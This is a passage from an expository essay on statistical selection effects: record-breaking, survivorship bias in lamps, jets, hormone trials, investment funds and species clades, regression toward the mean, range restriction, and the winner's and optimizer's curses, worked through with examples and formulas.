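Growing attempts also change the shape of the curve against calendar time. With exponential draws and a doubling each period, the best result soon rises by about 0.69 per period, in a straight line. With the power law in the table it soon grows by about 41 per cent per period. With normal draws it does slow down, but not by much. The best result averages 3.2 standard deviations after ten periods and 4.9 after twenty, by which time people have made about a million attempts. The average attempt is as good in the twentieth period as in the first. Anyone who plots the best result against the year, without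 a count of the attempts, could easily take this for steady progress. (Leaderboards are an obvious place to look for it.)

### Did more people break the Olympic records?

*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) quotes Yang's conclusion that the frequent breaking of Olympic records was "not due mainly to the increase in population". Krug reports that Yang estimated the population grew by a factor of about 1.08 in the four years between Games. At that rate, the long-run chance of a record in a given event is only 7.4 per cent at each Games, or one record every 54 years. Over the first twenty Games the model predicts 4.3 records per event, counting the first result, compared with 3.6 if the population had not grown. Athletes broke records much more often than the model predicts.

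This conclusion holds for population growth, but world population is a poor measure of the number of serious attempts at the pole vault, because participation in a sport can grow much faster. If the distribution of results stayed the same, the number of attempts would have to double every four years to produce a record at every second Games. No population grows that fast, though participation in a young sport might for a while.

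Results for each period cannot always settle the matter, even in principle. In the linear drift model, which Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, reviews, there is one draw per period and the mean of the distribution rises by *c* each time. The chance of a record settles at a constant here as well. For one distribution, the Gumbel, the chance of a record in period *n* is exactly

(1 − e^(−*c*))/(1 − e^(−*nc*)).

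With *g* in place of e^*c*, this is Yang's formula. The largest of *g* Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single Gumbel draw moved up by ln *g*, so the two models also give statistically identical series of results. On this scale, the best results in a sport whose athletes improve by 0.69 each period look like those in a sport that attracts twice as many equally good athletes each period. Distinguishing the two would require a count of the attempts or data on ordinary performances. The Gumbel is a natural choice because the largest of many normal or exponential draws approximately follows it.

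Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, put the question differently and asked how good the best result of a coming period should be if nothing changes. They used the best result of each year as a single draw. For *n* roughly normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they approximate the average maximum as

μ + σ(0.818 + 0.574*L* + 0.349*L*²), where *L* = ln ln *n*.

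The approximation is very good between 10 and 100 draws and poor for fewer than about five. For running times, the sign of the second term changes because lower times are better.

In the men's 100 metres at the German championships, the annual best times from 1973 to 1984 averaged 10.35 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.12. The predicted best time for the next twelve years was 10.15 seconds, and the actual best was 10.16. In 18 of 22 disciplines, the best result of the later period was within two standard errors of the prediction. In the other four, the discus, the 110-metre hurdles and the two walking events, the best results were better than predicted.

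Athletes may have improved even in disciplines where the best result fits the chance prediction. Gembris and colleagues also compared the averages of the annual bests in the two periods and found signs of improvement in ten disciplines, including six of the 18 whose best result agreed with the chance prediction. A single best result varies so much by luck that it can hide a moderate real gain. Scientific American's headline on a report of earlier work by Gembris, *Chance—Not Improved Skills—Explains Recent Record-Breaking in Sports*, is therefore too strong. It would be more accurate to say that chance could have produced many of those records.

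Worldwide, 1990s results in 11 of 19 disciplines differed by more than two standard errors from the chance prediction based on the 1980s. Nine of the 11, mostly running events, beat the prediction, while the discus and the hammer fell short of it. The 110-metre hurdles showed some of the clearest progress in Germany, but at world level they matched the chance prediction almost exactly. Perhaps German hurdlers were catching up with a world standard that was barely changing.

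Berdahl and colleagues collected 171 series containing 5,278 records, from athletics, video games, the growth rates of laboratory bacteria, computing power and giant pumpkins, among other things. Records in sport improved most slowly and those in technology fastest, and independent draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of the series. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they kept only series with at least ten new records. When each attempt is a single draw from a fixed distribution, the expected number of records reaches ten only after about 12,000 attempts, so the rule excluded most of the series that this simple model would produce. The result does show that these 171 series need some further explanation, such as a growing number of attempts or real improvement, but it can't show how common such series are. When they studied elite marathons more closely, they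 found that the records alone can hide much of the structure of the process behind them.

### Draws that depend on one another

The 1/*n* rule also fails when each result depends on the one before. If the dependence fades quickly, so that this year's result barely helps predict the result ten years from now, Godrèche and colleagues expect a long series to behave much like independent draws. If the dependence is strong, the chance of a record follows a different rule.

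The standard example is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step equally likely to go up or down. Godrèche and Luck give the expected number of records after *n* steps as about 2√(*n*/π) and the chance of a record at step *n* as about 1/√(π*n*). Both formulas hold for any continuous, symmetric distribution of steps.

| Length of series | Records, independent draws | Records, random walk |
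|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1,128 |

The walk sets many more records because each step starts from where the last one ended. A walker who has just set a record is at the highest point so far, so the next step has a one-half chance of going up and setting another. Records therefore come in bursts. They cluster in a similar way when one outstanding athlete dominates an event. Berdahl and colleagues mention the pole vaulter Sergey Bubka, who set 19 records in ten years.

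Across many walks, the average position stays at the starting point, since half of the walks are below it at any given time, but the average highest point keeps rising. With normal steps, it is about 7.4 standard deviations of a single step above the start after 100 steps, while the best of 100 independent normal draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single walk that ends far above its start really has moved, and its next value will probably be high too, but each step is equally likely to go up or down.

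Successive values are even more dependent in a process analysed by Godrèche and Luck, in which the velocity, instead of the position, follows a random walk, so movement in one direction tends to continue for a long time. The chance of a record at each step levels off at about 39 per cent, even though the process has no upward tendency and sets record lows just as often.

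## How does looking only at survivors create a trend?

In the dice game for selection by survival, the number on each die determined the step at which it left. Most real things fail less predictably. A better model gives each item a *hazard*, the chance that it fails in the next short interval if it has survived so far.

### Two kinds of lamp

Suppose a town puts up 1,000 street lamps that all look the same, though half are sturdy and half are fragile. Each month, a working sturdy lamp has a 0.1 chance of failing and a working fragile lamp has a 0.5 chance. These chances never change, and the town doesn't replace the lamps that fail.

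| Months completed | Sturdy lamps left | Fragile lamps left | Share of working lamps that fail next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 450 | 250 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 405 | 125 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 365 | 63 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 295 | 16 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 174 | under 1 | 0.10 |

In the first month 50 sturdy lamps and 250 fragile ones fail, or 30 per cent of the total. Of the 700 left, 45 sturdy lamps and 125 fragile ones fail in the second month, or 24 per cent. The failure rate falls because the fragile lamps tend to break sooner, leaving a larger share of sturdy ones, but an electrician who kept only the monthly totals might conclude that use strengthens a lamp. Running new lamps for five months before installing them would give the town more reliable lighting by removing most of the fragile lamps, without strengthening the rest.

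### How fast the failure rate falls

Any mixture of different constant hazards behaves like this, and a simple rule gives the speed. An item with hazard *h* is still there at time *t* with probability e^(−*ht*). To get the mean hazard among the survivors, weight each item by that probability:

*m*(*t*) = E[*h* e^(−*ht*)] / E[e^(−*ht*)].

Differentiating this gives

d*m*/d*t* = −(E[*h*² e^(−*ht*)] / E[e^(−*ht*)] − *m*(*t*)²).

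The bracket contains the mean of the survivors' squared hazards minus the square of their mean hazard, which is the variance. So the survivors' mean hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of their hazards. In monthly steps, the drop is the variance divided by 1 − *m*, where *m* is the mean hazard at the start of the month. The lamps start with a variance of 0.04 and a mean of 0.30, so the first drop is 0.04/0.7 = 0.057, from 0.300 to 0.243.

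If all the lamps had the same hazard, the variance would be zero and the failure rate would stay flat. The trend therefore needs differences between items, and it also uses them up. The variance among the surviving lamps is down to 0.008 after five months and 0.0004 after ten, by which time the decline is practically over. (If most of the lamps were fragile to begin with, the variance would grow for a while as the two kinds became more equal in number, and the decline would speed up before it faded.)

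In most populations there are more than two kinds of item. Demographers often assume that each person's hazard is a common hazard multiplied by a personal *frailty*, and that frailty follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with mean 1 and variance σ². Let *H* be the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard of a person with frailty 1 added up from the start. The share of people still alive is then (1 + σ²*H*)^(−1/σ²), and the survivors' average frailty is the rate at which the logarithm of that share falls as *H* grows:

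average frailty of survivors = 1/(1 + σ²*H*).

With σ² = 1, the survivors' average frailty equals the share still alive, so once half of the people have died, the rest are on average half as frail as the original group. The average keeps falling toward zero, because a gamma distribution includes people with hazards arbitrarily close to zero, but it falls more and more slowly. It halves when *H* reaches 1/σ², and halving it again takes a further rise of 2/σ². When failures are rare, there is little selection. If *H* is only 0.02, even a large frailty variance of 4 lowers the average by just 7 per cent.

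### Air conditioners that seemed to get more reliable

Frank Proschan of Boeing found a real case of this in the maintenance data for a fleet of jets. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in 2000), he pooled the times between successive failures of the jets' air-conditioning systems. The longer a system had run since its last failure, the less likely it seemed to fail. But when he analysed each airplane separately, the times followed an exponential distribution, which means that each airplane had a constant hazard. The hazard differed from one airplane to another. He then used a theorem that a mixture of distributions doesn't have a rising failure rate if none of the distributions in it has one.

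A trend can appear even if no airplane drops out of the data. Minitab's *Air conditioner reliability data*, a practice data set on 13 jets, describes units that went back into service after each repair. The items that end are the stretches between failures. Suppose two airplanes fly the same number of hours, one failing every 50 hours on average and the other every 200. The worse airplane accounts for four in five of all stretches, but the better one accounts for five in six of those longer than 200 hours. The pooled failure rate therefore falls from 17 per thousand hours just after a repair to about 7.5 after 200 hours without a failure.

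A single airplane has far fewer failures than the fleet, so the separate analyses could have missed a slight fall in each airplane's failure rate. For other fields, Proschan wrote only that a falling failure rate "may well be" the result of such a mixture.

### Real changes that selection hides

Vaupel and Yashin (1985) collected many such cases in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*. The rate at which former prisoners reoffend falls with time since release, as do the relapse rates of people trying to give up smoking or drinking. These rates could fall without anyone's risk changing if some people have reformed and others are incorrigible. In their example, 80 per cent of people have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a constant hazard of 0.01. The rate for the whole group starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75.

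The same can happen to any trait that is correlated with the hazard. Vaupel and Yashin imagine an anthropologist who finds that tomatoes at a market get cheaper during the day, although individual tomatoes hardly deteriorate. Customers buy the best ones first, so the average quality of the remaining tomatoes falls.

If each item's own hazard also changes with time, the rule gains a second term:

d*m*/d*t* = (average change in the survivors' own hazards) − (variance of the survivors' hazards).

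The two terms can cancel, so the failure rate can stay flat even while every item is wearing out. Human death rates rise with age, but Vaupel and Yashin point out in *The Deviant Dynamics* that an individual's risk rises faster than the observed rate for people born in the same year, because the frailer among them die earlier.

A real improvement can look like a deterioration. If a better fitting halves every lamp's chance of failing in the first month but makes no difference afterwards, more of the fragile lamps reach the second month, and the failure rate in that month is 28 per cent instead of 24. Vaupel and Yashin give a human example, in which paediatricians save frail children who later die at older ages. Mortality among the old rises, so geriatric medicine seems to be getting worse, although nobody's risk has gone up at any age. A disadvantaged population can also appear to have lower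 death rates in old age than an advantaged one, if more of its frail members died young.

### Why random assignment doesn't prevent it

Looking only at survivors can also create a correlation between two independent traits. Suppose half of all new houses are sturdy and half are pretty, independently, and that a house lasts a century if it is sturdy or if people keep repairing it because it is pretty. Three combinations last, in equal numbers: sturdy and pretty, sturdy and plain, and flimsy and pretty. All the plain survivors are sturdy, but only half of the pretty ones are. This makes it look as if builders sacrificed strength for beauty, even though pretty houses were as likely as plain ones to be built sturdy.

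This is *collider bias*, a false association created by conditioning on a common effect, in other words by looking only at cases in which that effect occurred. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argue that the same causal structure lies behind many of the biases that epidemiologists had described separately. The name comes from diagrams of causes, in which two arrows collide at the shared effect. In a medical trial, the diagram would be:

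treatment → still healthy after one year ← susceptibility → illness in the second year

At the start of a randomised trial, treatment is unrelated to susceptibility to illness, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Both affect who is still healthy a year later. Among the people who are still healthy, treatment and susceptibility are therefore related, and susceptibility also affects later illness.

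Suppose the town picks half its lamps at random and runs them at a higher voltage, which doubles each lamp's monthly chance of failing, to 0.2 for sturdy lamps and 1.0 for fragile ones. In the first month the high-voltage lamps fail twice as often as the normal-voltage lamps. In the second month they fail only 0.82 times as often, so the higher voltage appears to protect them. This happens because all the fragile high-voltage lamps have already failed, while 36 per cent of the remaining normal-voltage lamps are fragile. As those fragile lamps fail too, the ratio rises to 1.03 in the third month and 1.26 in the fourth, and eventually returns to 2.

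Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018) point out in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* that treated and untreated survivors will typically not be comparable, even in a randomised trial. Vaupel and Yashin showed that the resulting error can go in either direction. A treatment that helps only frail patients seems to wear off, because both groups increasingly consist of robust people whom it doesn't help. If everyone has the same initial risk but only some people respond to the treatment, the treatment seems to get stronger, because responders make up a growing share of the treated survivors. The hypothetical breast-cancer trial in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* also includes two hidden groups. The drug works on the tumours of half the patients and does nothing for the other half, whose tumours are more aggressive.

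The bias doesn't arise if a treatment adds the same amount to everybody's hazard, because it then removes frail and robust people in the same proportion, and the treated and untreated survivors stay comparable. Similarly, the old houses would show no link between sturdiness and beauty if each multiplied a house's chance of survival by a fixed factor.

### A drug that seemed to become protective

The best-known dispute about this concerns a trial in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports on 16,608 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79. The trial randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily hormone pill and 8,102 to a placebo. The main outcome was a heart attack or death from coronary heart disease. The trial ended early, after an average of 5.2 years, because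 the harms of the hormones outweighed the benefits.

The *hazard ratio* is the hazard in the hormone group divided by the hazard in the placebo group, so the hormones appear harmful when it is above 1. The ratio was 1.24 for the whole trial but changed from year to year.

| Year | Cases, hormones | Cases, placebo | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 23 | 1.81 | 1.09–3.01 |
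| 2 | 38 | 28 | 1.34 | 0.82–2.18 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 | 1.27 | 0.64–2.50 |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.74–2.12 |
| 5 | 29 | 19 | 1.45 | 0.81–2.59 |
| 6 and later | 28 | 37 | 0.70 | 0.42–1.14 |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the hormones were dangerous at first and protective after five years. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán used them as the main example in a 2010 commentary, which Wiener (2023) summarises in *The hazards of hazard ratios*. Hernán objected that a single average ratio depends on how long a trial runs. Reporting a ratio for each year doesn't solve the problem, because each yearly figure covers only women who have not yet had heart disease. If the hormones caused early heart attacks in the most susceptible women, fewer such women would later remain in the hormone group than in the placebo group. The hormone group's rate of heart disease could then be lower even if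 the pills were still harmful.

Manson and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They also could not rule out that the later ratios were low because many women had stopped taking the pills or because the numbers were small. A constant ratio of 1.24 lies inside every interval in the table except the last, although a test for a downward trend was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

The gamma formula suggests that selection alone could not have produced the fall in the ratio, because only about 2 per cent of the women had a heart attack or died of heart disease. If the true ratio was 1.81 throughout and the frailty variance was 4, the observed ratio would have dropped only to about 1.7 by the end. With gamma frailty, it could never have gone below 1, however long the trial lasted. Other distributions of frailty allow the ratio to cross 1, as the two kinds of lamp show, but half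 of all the lamps fail within about two months, a far larger share than the 2 per cent of women.

Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, tested the idea with simulated trials of the same size and number of cases. They set the true ratio at 1.81 throughout and gave some of the women a hidden trait that multiplied their risk by 25. The overall ratio was as low as 1.24 in only one of 6,000 simulated trials, and the ratio for the last period was never as low as 0.70. They also tried hidden risks that varied continuously among the women. Even in the most extreme version, only 9.6 per cent of the simulated trials had an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and 0.5 per cent had a last-period ratio below 0.70.

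Women who stopped taking their pills probably account for more of the fall. In the real trial 42 per cent of the hormone group stopped, and when Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated this without any hidden trait, the ratio declined more clearly than it had through selection. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because an analysis limited to women who kept taking their pills gave an overall ratio of 1.50, still below the first-year ratio of 1.81. The researchers think the harm itself probably declined with time, though they could not identify a mechanism. They took the first-year ratio as the true value in their simulations, but its interval runs from 1.09 to 3.01, so part of the apparent fall may be due to chance having made that ratio too high.

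An earlier trial, in women who already had heart disease, makes it less likely that the decline was only noise. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026), a review, reports that the hazard ratio in that trial fell from 1.52 in the first year to 0.67 in years four and five. Selection and a real decline in harm would both produce this pattern, so the cause is still unclear.

Survivorship seems to have biased the earlier observational studies more than these trials. Those studies had suggested that hormones cut the risk of heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* attributes the error to including women who were already taking hormones when the studies began, and who had therefore come through the dangerous early period. The same studies were roughly right about blood clots, strokes and breast cancer, so this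 selection did not distort every result.

### Funds that are still in business

In the airplane and hormone examples, the observer follows what remains over time. Sometimes the observer instead starts with today's survivors and looks back at their history, which is the best-known form of survivorship bias. A list of the investment funds that exist now leaves out those that closed, so the past returns on the list overstate how well funds did.

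Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that such a list can also make luck look like skill. Earlier studies had found that funds with good past returns tended to have good returns later. A similar pattern can appear if funds differ only in how much their returns vary and the worst performers disappear. For example, take 100 steady funds that return nothing every year and 100 volatile ones that gain or lose 20 per cent with equal chances. Any fund that loses 20 per cent closes at the end of the year. After two years, the survivors are the 100 steady funds and about 25 volatile ones that gained 20 per cent both times. The surviving funds that did best in the first year also did best in the second, although no manager has any skill. Brown and colleagues' numerical examples showed that this effect could be strong enough to account for the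 published evidence, but not that it actually did.

The result depends on the retention rule. Suppose a volatile fund closes only if its two annual returns add up to less than zero. The survivors then include funds that lost 20 per cent and recovered, but none that lost twice. The volatile survivors that lost in the first year all gained 20 per cent in the second, while those that gained in the first year averaged zero in the second. With the same returns, the survivors' performance now seems to reverse rather than persist.

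American funds appear to behave more like the second case. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) studied 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 1,346 were still operating at the end. It found that looking only at survivors weakened the evidence that performance persists. Funds seemed to close because of poor results over several years, not just the latest one. Those that closed had underperformed the others by about 4 percentage points a year.

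Carhart and colleagues also found that the bias raises average annual returns by 0.07 percentage points in samples covering a single year and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds often survive a single bad year, so few of the poor performers in a short sample have closed by its end. In a longer sample, most of the early bad years have had time to lead to closures. If one bad year were enough to close a fund, the bias would be the same in samples of any length. In the mathematical part of the paper, they assume that all returns are independent draws from one unchanged distribution, so the bias can grow without any difference in skill.

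Of the 725 funds that disappeared, 250 had no exact closing date on record, and 53 of those had no return data at all. Those 53 had probably failed, so the true bias is likely to be somewhat larger than the estimate.

### Why surviving groups of species seem to start fast

Palaeontologists also look back from survivors, over much longer periods. A *clade* is an ancestral species and all its descendants. Many large clades appear to have split into new species very quickly at first and then more slowly. Common explanations are that early species had empty habitats to fill, or that their development was unusually flexible. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, show that a similar pattern would appear even if the chances of splitting and dying out had never changed.

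In their model, every species splits in two at rate λ and goes extinct at rate μ, so the expected growth rate of a clade is λ − μ. Let *s* be the chance that a clade with one species survives to the present. A clade with two species survives unless both lines die out, so its chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)² = *s*(2 − *s*), which is 2 − *s* times as high. Clades that happened to split early are therefore more common among the survivors by that same factor. Their initial rate of splitting is

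(2 − *s*)λ, or almost 2λ when *s* is small.

At the very beginning, a surviving clade also has no extinctions, because losing its only species would have ended it. Its growth rate therefore starts near 2λ and falls to λ − μ. Earlier biologists named this effect the *push of the past*.

In the main example, a clade that began 500 million years ago has 10,000 species today. Each species has a 0.5 chance of extinction per million years, which implies a splitting rate of 0.5107 and an expected growth rate of 0.0107. The surviving clade appears to start by growing at a rate of about 1, nearly a hundred times as fast. Steady growth at 0.0107 would produce about 210 species, which is also the average over all clades that start this way, counting extinct ones as zero. Half of these clades die out within two million years and only 2.1 per cent survive to the present, so the survivors average 210 divided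 by 0.021, or 10,000 species.

For birds, Budd and Mann assume 10,000 living species and 70 million years of growth since the mass extinction that killed the other dinosaurs. The apparent rate begins at about 1.2 per million years, over ten times the underlying 0.107, and falls within five to ten million years. Bursts after mass extinctions can have the same cause. Suppose a clade on course for 1,000 living species shrank to a single species 250 million years ago. If it survived, we would expect it to have about 240 species today, but steady growth would have given it only three.

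All clades in this model have the same probabilities, so none is inherently sturdier than another. But some split early by chance, which makes them harder to wipe out, and a clade's risk of extinction falls as it grows. A survivorship trend can therefore come from differences that develop by chance, even without a mixture of fixed types.

Choosing large clades adds a further bias, which Budd and Mann call the *large clade effect*. If a clade ends up ten times as large as expected, the lineages that lead to its living species probably multiplied about ten times as fast as usual at the start, because chance has the most influence while there are few species. Even a biologist who picks a living species at random and studies its clade will tend to get a large one, with about twice as many species on average as a typical surviving clade. This is because large clades contain more of the species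 that could be picked, just as a passenger is more likely to arrive at a bus stop during a long gap between buses.

These calculations leave open the possibility that some early bursts are real. Budd and Mann grant that a real slowdown in diversification as habitats filled would resemble the large clade effect, and they say it is unclear how to tell the two apart. They take early bursts more seriously in short-lived clades, where survival has had less influence on which ones we see. The constant-rate model also fails for some groups. Trilobites diversified rapidly, then declined over a long period until they died out. Budd and Mann say no constant rate can realistically reproduce this pattern, although several mass extinctions may have contributed to it.

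## Are the retained items better, or only lucky?

The street lamps still working after ten months really were sturdier, on average, than the original thousand, so the town ended up with better lighting. The house that won the surveyor's plaque was no better than the nine that lost, so the town gained nothing from that selection. Both patterns are sampling artefacts. When a rule retains items by score, the retained items usually fall between these two extremes, depending on how noisy the score is.

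### Half of the lead is luck

Write an item's score as *S* = *Q* + *N*, where *Q* is its true quality and *N* is noise that averages zero and is independent of quality. A fresh test of the same item has the same *Q* and a new *N*. The *reliability* of the score is the share of its variance that is true quality:

λ = Var(*Q*)/(Var(*Q*) + Var(*N*)).

Suppose a town scores many houses and keeps the top 10 per cent. Quality and noise both follow normal distributions with equal variances, so λ is one half. The top tenth of a normal distribution starts at 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and averages 1.755. If the town scores the retained houses again, they will average about 0.88 standard deviations above the original mean.

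With equal variances the reason is simple. Quality and noise have the same distribution, so they are interchangeable, and on average each must supply half of any given lead over the mean. The half that comes from quality recurs on the second test, and the half that comes from noise doesn't. At other reliabilities, the best straight-line prediction of quality from the score has slope Cov(*Q*, *S*)/Var(*S*). Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance is just Var(*Q*), so the slope is λ. Measured from the mean of the whole group,

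average on a fresh test = average true quality = λ × average first score.

This is *regression toward the mean*. The top tenth would average 1.40 on the fresh test if the reliability, λ, were 0.8, but only 0.35 if it were 0.2. For the ten identical houses, λ was zero.

The retained houses in the equal-variance example are much better than the rest. Their average true quality is 1.24 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and only one in twenty is worse than the average house. But only about a third of them would make the top tenth again.

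Regression toward the mean also appears when going from the second test back to the first. The houses that scored highest on the second test averaged only 0.88 on the first, and the spread of the town's scores was the same both times, so houses are not becoming more alike. Retesting only the best houses will show a decline, and retesting only the worst will show an improvement. If a council puts speed cameras at the sites that had the most accidents last year, accidents there will probably fall even if the cameras do nothing.

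Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, criticises a method in psychology that does not account for this. Researchers who study unconscious learning often pick out the participants who score at or below chance on a test of awareness. If these people still do better than chance on a task, the researchers conclude that they learned it unconsciously. Measurement errors tend to cancel out over a whole group, but not in a subgroup chosen for its low scores, since some of those people were aware and merely unlucky on the test. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose awareness and performance had a correlation of 0.28. The supposedly unaware participants averaged 64 on performance, compared with 101 for the whole group and zero for chance.

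### Why the score predicts less among the retained

The correlation between score and true quality is √λ, or 0.71, among all the houses, but only about 0.38 among the retained tenth. This drop, known as *range restriction*, happens because the retained scores are all high and differ much less from one another, while noise still obscures the differences in quality.

To get the formula, measure score and quality in standard deviations of the whole group, and let *r* be their correlation there. Quality is then *r* times the score plus a remainder with variance 1 − *r*². Selection on the score leaves this relation alone. Let *u* be the score's standard deviation after selection divided by its standard deviation before. The score now accounts for a variance of only *r*²*u*², and the remainder is as large as ever. The new correlation is the square root of the score's share of the total:

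*r*′ = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

For the top tenth of a normal distribution, *u* is 0.41, so a correlation of 0.71 falls to 0.38. But an extra point of score still corresponds to half a point of quality on average.

Universities meet this problem when they check their entrance exams, because they have no degree results for the applicants they turned away. With 500 applicants for 200 places, results are missing for 60 per cent. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, describe how researchers use a version of the formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the one among those admitted. It assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same at every score. Many studies don't make the correction. The psychologist Cyril Burt, whom *Correcting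 the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes, called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people it let in. (For the same reason, a safety test that decides which AI models a company releases may be a good gate and still rank the released models poorly.)

Within the retained tenth, a new score is more informative than the old one. It has a correlation of 0.61 with true quality, because the town has not selected on its noise. Two new surveyors' scores would have a correlation of 0.5 across all the houses but only 0.37 across the retained ones, because true quality varies less among them. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models committees and rankings as chains of noisy judgements, and gives this explanation for why reviewers can agree less about a pool that somebody has already narrowed.

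### Why the chosen option disappoints

Often the retention rule keeps only the highest score. In an auction for something worth the same to every bidder, such as an oil lease, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated its value most. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and many fields now use the name for any overestimate that comes from selecting on a noisy estimate. Arbuzov calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate, facing nine others who each bid their own noisy estimate, wins only when all nine underestimate the value, about once in 500 auctions.

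When the items differ in quality, the highest of *n* scores overestimates that item's true quality by an average of (1 − λ) times the score's expected lead over the mean, where λ is the reliability of the scores. The highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so at a reliability of one half the overestimate averages 0.77 standard deviations.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 article on decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options, and each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the analyst could repeat it many times. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. On average it will turn out worse than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *V* be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Then

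*V*(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ *V*(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ *V*(best) − μ(best).

The first step holds because no option is truly better than the best one, and the second because the chosen option has the highest estimate. The estimate for the best option is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero and the first expression can't average less than zero. The first expression averages more than zero whenever the decision maker sometimes passes over the best option for one with a higher estimate.

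With three equally good options and normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. Disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, but the 2006 article overstated the reduction. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding an error in their simulation. If the three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as the article reported. If they are two standard deviations apart, the decision maker picks the best one 92 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21.

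The curse can occur even when the decision is good. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the error is in the estimate of what the decision is worth. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish how far the estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value from the *regret*, which is how much better the best option would have been. People tend to confuse the two. If three options are equally good, the regret is zero whichever one the decision maker picks, but the estimate is still 0.85 too high.

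Every estimate can be unbiased and the chosen one still be too high, because "unbiased" describes what happens when the true value is fixed and the estimate varies. The decision maker instead knows the estimate but not the true value. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler calculate the average true value given the estimate, using Bayes' rule and a prior distribution for how good such options usually are. In the houses example, this means multiplying each lead over the mean by λ, after which the retained houses no longer fall short of their estimates on average. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where the prior would come from.

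When all the scores are equally reliable, this correction lowers the high estimates but doesn't change the ranking. When some scores are noisier than others, it can change the ranking and therefore the choice. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has an exact label, 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of the nine holds 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the exactly labelled box holds. Arbuzov similarly explains that small units, such as small schools in a league table, tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking because their averages are noisier.

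A significance threshold has a similar effect. Journals and researchers pay most attention to statistically significant results, and a small study of a weak effect can reach significance only if chance greatly exaggerates the effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with a 6 per cent chance of a significant result. The significant results overstated the true effect 9.7 times on average, and 24 per cent of them had the wrong sign. In the guide's example of what can follow, an early trial puts a drug's hazard ratio at 0.65 when the truth is 0.92. The researchers plan a second trial with 500 patients, far too few to detect so small a benefit, and it finds nothing. People then conclude that the result failed to replicate, although the drug's true effect has not changed.

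### Items that are good at the test

So far all the noise has been new on each test, but some errors recur. Suppose the surveyor always gives extra points for fresh paint, and that half of the variance in scores is true quality, a quarter is paint and a quarter is ordinary noise. The top tenth again averages 1.755. A second visit by the same surveyor gives 1.32, but only 0.88 of that is due to quality. The retest removes the effect of ordinary noise but not of paint, so the town needs a test that doesn't reward paint to find out how good the houses are.

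Fresh data may not help if the model used to interpret them is wrong. Analysts often choose an option using one half of their data and evaluate it on the other half, so that luck in the first half doesn't inflate the estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the predicted benefit of the chosen treatment is entirely illusory despite this precaution. The model is very accurate on the historical data as a whole but badly wrong in a region where data are sparse, and the optimizer picks a treatment from that region.

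Once owners know that paint raises scores, they can also paint on purpose, just as AI developers can tune a model to a benchmark. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less trustworthy when people start to aim at it. If every owner paints, the average score goes up but no house is sounder. If only some owners paint, the retained group will contain too many painted houses. It may still be better than average, unless painting uses up money that would have gone into repairs.

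Let *G* be the points a house gets for paint, and ignore other noise, so that *S* = *Q* + *G*. With normal distributions, selecting high scores raises average quality only if

Var(*Q*) + Cov(*Q*, *G*) > 0.

Suppose an item's score is its true quality plus points for its paint. If the standard deviation of the paint points is three times that of quality, and the two have a correlation of −0.5, then items with higher scores tend to have lower quality. The top tenth by score is about a third of a standard deviation below average in true quality.

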